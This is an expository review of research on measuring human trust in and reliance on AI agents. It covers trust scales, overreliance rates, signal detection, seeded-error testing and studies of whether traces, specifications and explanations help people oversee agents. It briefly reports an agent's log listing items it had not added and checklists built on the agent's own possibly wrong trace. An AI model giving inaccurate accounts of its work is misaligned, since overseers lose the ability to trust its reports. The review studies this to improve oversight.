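Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky settings, and only two gave direct evidence about behaviour. In one, people who saw the AI make errors lowered their trust ratings, but their reliance fell by less. In the other, raising the risk changed stated trust more than it changed reliance. Two studies are limited evidence, but if the pattern holds for agents, a drop in a company's trust scores after a bad incident wouldn't necessarily mean that customers have started checking their bookings.

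Part of the gap may arise because trust scales also measure people's general propensity to trust, which may have little influence on what they do. In the skin-lesion study, this propensity was the most consistent predictor of scores on the Trust in AI Scale. But according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that it didn't predict how much people relied on AI.

Asking about behaviour directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), users of a tool for reviewing scientific literature rated how far they trusted its summaries without further human checking. The researchers do not treat a high rating as evidence that users would skip the check.

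Attitudes measured by trust scales do predict some behaviour. Kopka and colleagues asked 385 people what they would do about a set of symptoms, showed them AI advice, and asked again. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, trust scores correlated at 0.37 with switching to it. If half of a group switched and half scored high on trust, a correlation of 0.37 would mean that about 68% of the high scorers switched, against 32% of the low scorers. A correlation of that size is useful for forecasting what a group will do but poor for predicting what any one person will do. The participants were also making hypothetical choices about symptoms they did not have.

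Fike and colleagues' review includes a study in which trust strongly predicted whether people adopted ChatGPT and kept using it. Trust may matter even more when people delegate to an agent, because they have to decide whether to do so before there is any work to inspect. This is an inference that needs testing with agents people can hand tasks to.

### What a company can learn from a scale

The travel company could use a scale to find out whether people avoid its agent because they distrust it or because they are unfamiliar with it. A free trial might win over people who are unfamiliar with the agent, but it would do little for those who object to surprise charges. The company should ask about searching and paying separately, and ask people directly which actions need approval first.

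A trust scale can partly show whether an explanation helps, if the company knows how good the agent's work was. Suppose it tests a new explanation on two versions of the agent, one usually right and the other often wrong. If trust rises from 4 to 5 for both, the explanation has only made customers more confident. If trust rises for the better agent and falls for the worse one, the explanation has helped customers tell them apart. Under a similar standard in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), trust should change with evidence about performance, and people's actions should match the risk. Ratings can test only whether trust changes this way. To learn whether a customer would turn down the booking with the extra fee, the company has to offer one and record what the customer does.

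## Measuring reliance and its calibration

Reliance is behaviour, so the direct way to measure it is to record what people do with an agent's work. Asking people how much they rely on it is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

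Suppose a customer gives a booking agent 100 tasks and decides each time whether to accept the result. The agent does 80 of them well.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done well | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Done badly | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Three rates describe the customer's behaviour:

acceptance rate = work accepted / all work = 90/100 = 90%

overreliance rate = bad work accepted / all bad work = 14/20 = 70%

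underreliance rate = good work rejected / all good work = 4/80 = 5%

The customer makes 76 + 6 = 82 right decisions. Accepting everything without looking would have produced 80, so reviewing 100 bookings gained two.

Anyone comparing studies has to check what each rate is a share of. The 14 bad results that the customer accepted are 70% of the bad work, 16% of the accepted work and 14% of all the work. Raees and Papangelis use another definition in their appendix, where overreliance is the share of initial disagreements between a person and the AI in which the person gave up their own correct answer.

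Studies also need to report overreliance and underreliance separately. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). A combined score like this can improve simply because people accept more advice from a system that is usually right.

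### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, 30 of the requests are bad, and the user approves 97% of them all.

| How the user decides | Sound requests approved | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the bad ones | 970 | 0 |
| Approves 97% at random | about 941 | about 29 |
| Refuses only sound ones | 940 | 30 |

The approval rate is the same in every row, so it can't show whether the user is perfect or useless. It becomes informative once the number of bad requests is known. If 100 of the 1,000 were bad, a user who refused only 30 must have approved at least 70 bad ones.

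### Measures that need a first answer

Much of the research on reliance uses a judge-advisor design, in which a person gives an answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, according to the formula in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

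weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a traveller expects a change to cost 150 dollars but settles on 120 after the agent estimates 110, the weight is (120 − 150)/(110 − 150), or 0.75. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it fully would give 1. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right.

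Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues tested the two measures on people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means people switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when the advice was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. The small difference suggests that they could hardly recognise wrong advice and were mostly just reluctant to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues read the high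 self-reliance as a sign that they could recognise it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, in which people were somewhat more discerning. They adopted opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even so, they would have done better to switch every time. Opposing advice was right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13%, so always switching would have been right in about 62% of disagreements, compared with about 52% for the choices people made after seeing the advice.

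These measures suit agents badly because the user often has no first answer. A traveller who had already found the Thursday flight and added up the charges would have little need for the agent. Requiring a first answer can also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrests. They found that people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to the right amount of reliance, but were no better at telling when to rely on the AI.

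Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures also excludes every case in which the user's first answer agrees with the advice. With an agent, that would exclude a traveller who misses the same 40-dollar fee that the agent missed. The pair also does not cover someone who keeps the agent's flight but changes the seat.

Researchers have good reason to ask for a first answer, because without one they can't tell whether the AI misled a person or the person would have made the same mistake alone. The 70% overreliance rate in the example doesn't separate these two cases. But 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer, so their results may not carry over to people who hand a whole task to an agent.

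### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell good work from bad and how readily they object. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to human oversight, treating an overseer as someone who looks for signs of trouble in a system's behaviour. The reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each piece of work is and rejects the work if that impression passes a threshold. In the usual model, the impressions from good and bad work form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

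Let H be the share of bad work that the customer rejects (0.30) and F the share of good work that the customer rejects (0.05). The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.52 + 1.64 ≈ 1.1

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (−0.52 − 1.64) ≈ 1.1

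Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the customer couldn't tell good work from bad. At 1.1, if one bad booking and one good one were picked at random, the bad one would look more suspicious about 79% of the time, which is useful but far from dependable.

The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A criterion of 1.1 means the customer strongly favours accepting bookings and rejects one only if it looks very suspicious. The sign depends on what counts as the signal. Berger and colleagues count correct advice as the signal and accepting it as a hit, so the same customer would have a criterion of −1.1 under their definition.

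A high criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. For a reviewer with a given sensitivity, the cheapest criterion is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(good tasks / bad tasks) × (cost of rejecting good work / cost of accepting bad work)]

If both errors are equally harmful, the best criterion is ln(4)/1.12, or about 1.2, and the customer is already close to it. If accepting a bad booking is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the best criterion falls to about −0.8.

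| Policy | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected | Cost if errors are equal | Cost if accepting bad work is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| The customer | 14 | 4 | 18 | 144 |
| Same sensitivity, criterion of −0.8 | about 2 | about 48 | 50 | 65 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

When the errors cost the same, the customer can improve only by getting better at spotting faults. With the tenfold cost, the customer should be much more suspicious, and even rejecting everything would be better than continuing as before. A 70% overreliance rate can therefore be close to the best a reviewer can do or a serious problem, depending on what the errors cost.

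Benk and Miller show that the criterion can change without a visible change in accuracy. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between people who worked alone and people who had various kinds of AI help. But those who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with it. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had about the same criterion as those who worked alone.

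The signal in this experiment was the theme, not an AI error, so the shift doesn't directly measure how ready people are to accept an AI's work. Each person also judged only 20 puzzles, too few to estimate any individual's threshold precisely.

### Decision-theoretic benchmarks

A reviewer can go wrong by accepting too much or too little work overall, or by accepting about the right amount but choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the resulting losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. They use four scores:

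- R∅, the baseline, is the score from the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI or always following one's own answer.
- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rᵐ is the ideal decision-maker's score if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does.
- B is the real person's score.

Reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R∅), and discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R∅). Both are shares of R − R∅, the most anyone could gain by judging case by case.

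The framework requires the person's own answer to each question, but the same calculation can be used for accepting or rejecting an agent's work if each correct decision scores one point. The result depends on how many of the 20 faults a careful reader could have detected from what the customer saw.

| | All 20 faults detectable | Only 10 detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (accept everything) | 80 | 80 |
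| Benchmark | 100 | 90 |
| Benchmark when accepting 90 tasks | 90 | 90 |
| The customer | 82 | 82 |
| Reliance loss | 50% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 40% | 80% |

If every fault was detectable, the customer accepted too many bookings and also chose some of the wrong ones. If only ten faults were detectable, 90 was the right number to accept, and the whole loss came from choosing the wrong ones. A company that told this customer to be more suspicious would be right only in the first case.

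Guo and colleagues applied the framework to a 2021 experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people overrely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis probably overstates that loss, because its ideal decision-maker nearly knows the answers already, but a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusion.

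The framework can also show that an experiment was never likely to be informative. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from people's answers. Such a study can't reveal much about how well people combine their own judgement with an AI's.

### Comparing users with a Bayesian learner

Reliance on an agent starts when the user decides whether to delegate, before there is any work to accept. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied the beliefs behind that decision in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). In their preregistered experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten items. For each item, people chose whether to answer it themselves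 or delegate it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next item right.

The researchers compared these estimates with those of a learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Such a learner can treat an initial belief as a number of imaginary past results. A belief of 70% with a weight of ten is like having seen seven successes and three failures. After one real failure, the estimate becomes 7/11, or 63.6%. In general, the change after result number t is

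(result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and n₀ is the weight of the initial belief. To find n₀, Biswas and colleagues asked people in advance what they would believe after a success and after a failure. Someone who starts at 70% and answers "73%" and "64%" has a weight of about ten.

People revised their beliefs in the right direction but, on average, only about half as far as the Bayesian learner (0.52 times the ideal change). After the failure in the example, their estimates would drop by about 3 points instead of 6. Random error in people's answers to the hypothetical questions may explain some of this gap, since it could make them look less responsive than they were.

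Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. An AI's performance at grammar is some evidence about its performance at planning, so it might be reasonable for users to carry over part of their belief.

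People who believed the AI was more accurate delegated more, while people who were more confident in themselves delegated less after controlling for their beliefs about the AI. Correcting a user's beliefs could therefore change how much they delegate, but only if they find out how the work turned out. The customer in the 100-task example accepts 90 results and might count all of them as successes. A perfect Bayesian learner with that evidence would eventually conclude that the agent is right about 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

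### Testing with seeded errors

In ordinary use, nobody knows how many faults a reviewer missed. A seeded-error test solves this by placing known faults among real work. Suppose the travel company has staff approve each booking before the agent charges a card. The company could run a test like this:

1. Choose the fault types. Past failures suggest some, such as an omitted fee, a wrong date or an extra action that nobody requested. Each fault should break a written requirement and be detectable from what the reviewer sees.
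2. Create each faulty booking by changing one detail of a sound one. Show the sound version to other reviewers, to see how often they reject it.
3. Fix the frequency, for example 20 faults in 1,000 bookings. A higher frequency gives more data but may teach reviewers to expect faults.
4. Place the faults at random. Reviewers may know that tests take place, but not when.
5. Block every seeded booking from going through, whatever the reviewer decides.
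6. Record the decision, the reason for any rejection and the reviewer's confidence from 0 to 100. Rejecting a booking with a hidden fee because of its departure time shouldn't count as detecting the fee.
7. Report the detection rate and the rate of rejecting sound bookings, each with an interval.

Step 7 matters because the numbers are usually small. If reviewers catch 6 of the 20 faults, the detection rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 54%. If they then catch 10 of 20 with a new display, the interval is about 27% to 73%, and the company can't conclude that the display helped. Catching 60 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 24% to 37%, but including 200 faults at the same frequency would take 10,000 bookings. These intervals assume that the results are independent. If four reviewers see five faults each, one careless reviewer affects five results, so the true uncertainty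 is greater.

Confidence ratings show whether reviewers know how good their checking is. In the 100-task example, 76 of the 90 accepted results were sound, or 84%. A reviewer who was 95% sure on average when accepting work would be overconfident by about 11 percentage points.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. The researchers recorded what people checked, where they looked, how confident they felt and whether they caught the defect. These measures help explain why someone missed a defect. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a sign of trouble may be unavailable to the overseer, or the overseer may fail to notice it or may misjudge what it means. A better display might help someone who never saw the fee, but it would do little for someone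 who saw it and assumed that the fare included it.

### Ethics and realism

A seeded test involves some deception, so the company should tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests and tell them afterwards which faults they missed. It also shouldn't discipline people over a handful of results, because a reviewer who catches half of all faults in the long run will still catch at most one of five seeded faults nearly a fifth of the time. Customers are harder to test because they haven't agreed to check the agent for the company's benefit, and a false price could cause them to miss a real flight. Testing paid volunteers on imaginary trips avoids both problems, but the volunteers have less reason to care about the result.

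*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled studies of oversight for using mostly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Seeding faults into ordinary work only partly answers this criticism. People who know about the tests may look harder than usual, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, as Mohammadi found with a model judge. Both would make the measured detection rate too high. A reviewer who catches the agent's own mistake in a supposedly sound booking will also appear to have raised a false alarm, so the company should examine such rejections before counting them as errors.

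### One measure for two concepts

Benk and Sokol object that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way. Studies have linked both to how often people follow an AI's recommendations. To test whether trust is appropriate, researchers typically vary how trustworthy the AI is and check whether people's reliance rises and falls with it.

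The objection is right about tests that record only decisions. Suppose one reviewer checks every price because they distrust the agent's arithmetic, while another trusts the agent completely but checks every price because company rules require it. They could catch the same faults and get identical reliance scores, but they would probably behave differently if the company dropped the rule. To tell them apart, the company could ask each reviewer how likely the next booking is to be right before showing it. Comparing those answers with the agent's success rate would measure the calibration of trust, and the decisions would measure reliance. Biswas and colleagues recorded beliefs and decisions separately in this way.

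Benk and Sokol object more broadly that calibration needs somebody who can say what is correct, and this objection applies to every rate in this section. They add that Guo and colleagues' framework works only for problems with known goals and a known value for each outcome. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that users' own criteria for a correct result are subjective and change. A company testing an agent that plans holidays could ask customers to write down their criteria beforehand, though seeing the plan may give some of them good reasons to revise the list.

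## Whether explanations help people catch an agent's errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that users' criteria changed while watching people work with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses websites and runs code. They mainly wanted to know whether people could find the agent's mistakes by looking at what it had done. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, and used each study to improve the display for the next.

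### What people missed in an ordinary trace

In the first study, the display listed the agent's plan and each action, with regular screenshots. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two young children would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

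In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, an assumption that changes the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

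People did better on the other tasks, getting wrong results in five of ten attempts to collect recipes and one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the user believed the log, which listed three added items, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

These are joint failures of the agent and its user, and no participant did the tasks without a trace, so the numbers don't measure how much the trace helped. They do show that a person can accept a wrong price even with every step and screenshot available. Most participants found the record long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer seemed odd.

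### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand from finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with phrases linked to marked-up screenshots. The specification was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, such as that a train search covered only Fridays. It also listed assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes wouldn't want to bring guests.

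Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and could still open the full trace. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

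Each display had its own questions, so the specification may have done best partly because its questions were easier. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as correct.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained, "I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows the order of the steps but little of what happened within them, so the process can look right even when the agent copied the wrong number from the right page.

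The specification separated the evidence from the order of events, which some participants found confusing. Participants opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from leading people to check the full trace more often.

### Faster checks but no more errors caught

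For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new design. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

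The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with the new design − average with the ordinary trace) / pooled standard deviation

When people caught an error, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new design. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the gap is −41/62, or −0.67. Multiplying by J, a small-sample correction slightly below 1, brings it to −0.65. If the times follow bell curves, a randomly chosen catch with the new design would be faster than one with the ordinary trace about 68% of the time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

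| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide enough that the new design could have saved a great deal of time or added a little, and could have made verdicts moderately worse or much better. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and the rise is the largest of several subgroup results, so the true effect is probably smaller. The intervals for time and confidence may also be too narrow, because their formula treats several verdicts from one person as if they came from different people.

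The published averages also show that people caught 13 of 24 errors with each display. People gave two more correct verdicts with the new design, both on right answers that had been rejected with the ordinary trace. So I see no sign in this study that the new design helped anyone catch an error they would otherwise have missed.

Users' confidence also became a less useful warning of errors with the new design. With the ordinary trace, their average confidence was 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new design, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so feeling unsure would no longer have helped users decide which answers to double-check. But people missed only 11 errors with each display, so a larger study might find a weaker pattern.

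The green ticks may be partly responsible, as the researchers suspect. They based the ticks on the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed participants a tick that appeared to confirm it.

### When checking is worth the effort

The effort of checking an AI's answers may help explain these mixed results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. When the researchers made the task harder, people used the explanations and overrelied less than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for correct work. People would also give up some money for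 an AI with more understandable explanations. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

For an agent's user, the choice can be written as

expected cost = effort of checking + p × (1 − d) × L

where p is the chance that the work is wrong, d is the share of faults that the check reveals, and L is the loss from accepting a fault. Suppose the flight agent overcharges by 25 dollars on one booking in five, and the traveller values a minute at 50 cents. The other numbers below are also invented, and the table leaves out the cost of putting a fault right.

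| Option | Minutes | Faults revealed | Effort | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | 0 | 0% | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Redo the search | 15 | 100% | $7.50 | $0 | $7.50 |
| Read the full trace | 12 | 60% | $6.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Read one line with the total price | 1 | 90% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

If the only explanation is the full trace, the traveller's cheapest option is to ignore it and accept the booking, although this would look like careless overreliance. The price line changes the decision because it lets the traveller check the booking with much less effort than redoing the search. If a fault cost 250 dollars, accepting without checking would have an expected cost of 50 dollars, and even redoing the search would be worthwhile.

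An explanation can also change the traveller's estimate of p. If a fluent summary convinces the traveller that only 2% of bookings are wrong, when the true figure is still 20%, accepting the booking seems to cost 50 cents and reading the price line 55 cents. The traveller then skips a check that was well worth making. This is persuasion, because the explanation changed the traveller's belief without providing evidence about the booking.

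The simplest version of the account is that an explanation helps when it makes checking the agent's work easier than redoing the task, and otherwise only persuades people to accept it. The first two Microsoft studies mostly fit this account. The ordinary trace took a lot of effort to read, and the flowchart was easy to approve of without examining what the agent had found.

### Explanations that raise confidence without evidence

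A plan is an extreme case because the agent writes it before there are any results to check. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers examined how users' involvement at each stage affected trust and results. The agent could work well if the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But plans that merely seemed plausible easily led people to misplace their trust, and taking part in the planning didn't ensure that they trusted the agent appropriately.

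The cost account suggests why. The flight agent's plan is sensible and quick to read, but the agent can follow it exactly and still leave out the 40-dollar fee. Editing the plan lets the user control what the agent intends to do, but doesn't show whether it will add up the charges correctly.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel completes a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did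 not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

This also fits the account, because to check a written claim about how shapes rotate across a grid, a person has to trace the shapes through the grid, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

Explanations that persuade people to follow an AI's advice can improve results if the AI is usually right. It was usually right in the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, where explanations made people follow more advice without making them better at spotting bad advice. People scored 66.9% with the fullest display, but would have scored 75% by following all of the AI's advice. The same display would presumably make results worse if the AI were usually wrong.

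People may also look for the wrong signs in an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help, and found that the features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer differed from the ones people trusted. Overall, the teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct one. But when one AI had agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of those chances.

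### Opposite effects of the same explanation

An explanation can help someone check an AI's advice and also persuade them to accept it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw which features had contributed to each piece of advice. The researchers were especially interested in cases where a person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

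Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more mistakes. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own wrong answers by following good advice.

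Suppose better understanding prevents six of these mistakes in every 100 decisions, while extra trust and a weaker sense of responsibility cause five. The net effect is one fewer mistake, so a researcher who measured only the total would conclude that explanations hardly matter. A designer who could keep the understanding without the extra trust would do much better.

The evidence for the two routes is weaker than evidence from a direct experiment. Matschak and colleagues controlled who saw an explanation, but not how transparent, competent or responsible each person considered the AI. People inclined to trust machines might both rate the AI as competent and follow its mistakes, whatever explanation they saw. The task also involved single predictions, so the balance between the two effects could differ for an agent's work.

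### When people can check the reasoning

Cohen and colleagues also ran two larger experiments, with 20 people in each group. In both, the AI was right on six questions out of ten. One experiment used the visual puzzles again, and the other used questions from the law-school admission test, which ask people to analyse a short argument.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
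|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Law-school questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Law-school questions | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Law-school questions | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Law-school questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

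On the visual puzzles, people seem to have been less able to recover from the AI's mistakes when they saw the fluent explanation than when they saw a plain set of probabilities. But the comparison across all four kinds of AI support just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). If the kind of support made no difference, differences at least this large would occur about one time in 18.

The two groups are also harder to compare because they faced different mistakes. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised image model, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Recoveries may also undercount the errors people noticed, because an answer counted only if the person chose the correct panel. People working alone were right only 24.6% of the time, so some may have rightly doubted the AI and then chosen another wrong panel.

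The law-school results are more favorable to explanations. People with AI-written explanations accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, so persuasion alone can't account for the results. They were right 72.5% of the time and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. A reader can compare a stated reason with the argument on the page, so checking may take much less effort here than with a visual pattern. People still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

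The strength of the evidence on corrected mistakes is uncertain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error. They conclude only that no single kind of support was consistently best. They add that the two experiments differed in the task, the models and the quality of the explanations, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

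### Showing decisions the agent made unasked

An agent can do exactly what the user typed and still produce something the user can't use. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks for the price of aquarium tickets for a school group. The agent assumes that every child is a state resident, and the teacher learns of the surcharge for non-residents on arrival. The price was correct for a group of residents, so checking the website would have confirmed it. To find the problem, the teacher needed to know that residency affected the price and that the agent had made an assumption about it.

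This second team, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tested a display that shows where an agent could have chosen differently. They gave 48 people with some knowledge of statistics two questions about data, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Experts had identified nine defensible ways to analyse each question, and the results ranged from positive to negative. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the most extreme result in one direction. For the other, they saw three or all nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. Participants gave their own estimate for each question before and after seeing the analyses.

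When people saw alternatives, their weight of advice for the extreme result fell by 0.28, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the result) to 1 (adopting it). The standardised effect was −0.63, with an interval from −0.99 to −0.24, so this is firmer evidence than the Microsoft results. People also spent 138 seconds longer on the display and found it more demanding. They rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model to change.

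Every analysis shown was defensible, so the experiment measured how much people deferred to one reasonable choice, not whether they could catch errors. Showing the most extreme result alone also maximized the difference that seeing the alternatives could make. The team excluded some outlying answers, which it had not planned to do when it registered the study.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tried something similar while the agent was still working. They built a side panel called Sidecar, which reads the agent's run and lists decisions that the user's request left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a potluck dinner needs. It also suggests ideas to explore, and users can ask it questions without changing the agent's work.

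Sixteen people each did one task with the Sidecar panel and one without it, making either short videos or small web applications. They reported considering more alternatives with the panel (a median of 6 versus 4 on a seven-point scale), but also found the work more mentally demanding (5 versus 2.5). The panel didn't lengthen the waits, and people spent 13% of them in other browser tabs instead of 35%. Six participants said they noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working and they could still step in. These reports are encouraging, but Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether people deferred less to the agent or caught more of its errors.

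### Results that the cost account doesn't fit

The final Microsoft design is the clearest problem for the simple account. It made successful checks faster, but people caught no more errors and felt more confident about the ones they missed. In the formula, it reduced effort without increasing d, the share of faults that a check reveals. An easy check is of little use if its evidence comes from the same mistaken record as the answer. The laboratory setting may also have hidden some of the benefit, because participants could search the web and many redid the task with both displays. Fewer people would make that effort at home, where a quick check might make more difference.

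The specification in the second Microsoft study and the alternatives in the Washington study are awkward for the account in the opposite way, because both seemed to improve people's judgement while taking more of their time. A defender of the account could reply that running eight more analyses would have taken far longer than 138 seconds, so the display still took less time than doing the work alone. That is true, but it makes the account hard to refute, because one can nearly always find a slower alternative after the fact. To test the account properly, researchers would have to measure in advance how long the task and the check each take, and what share of faults a careful reader could find.

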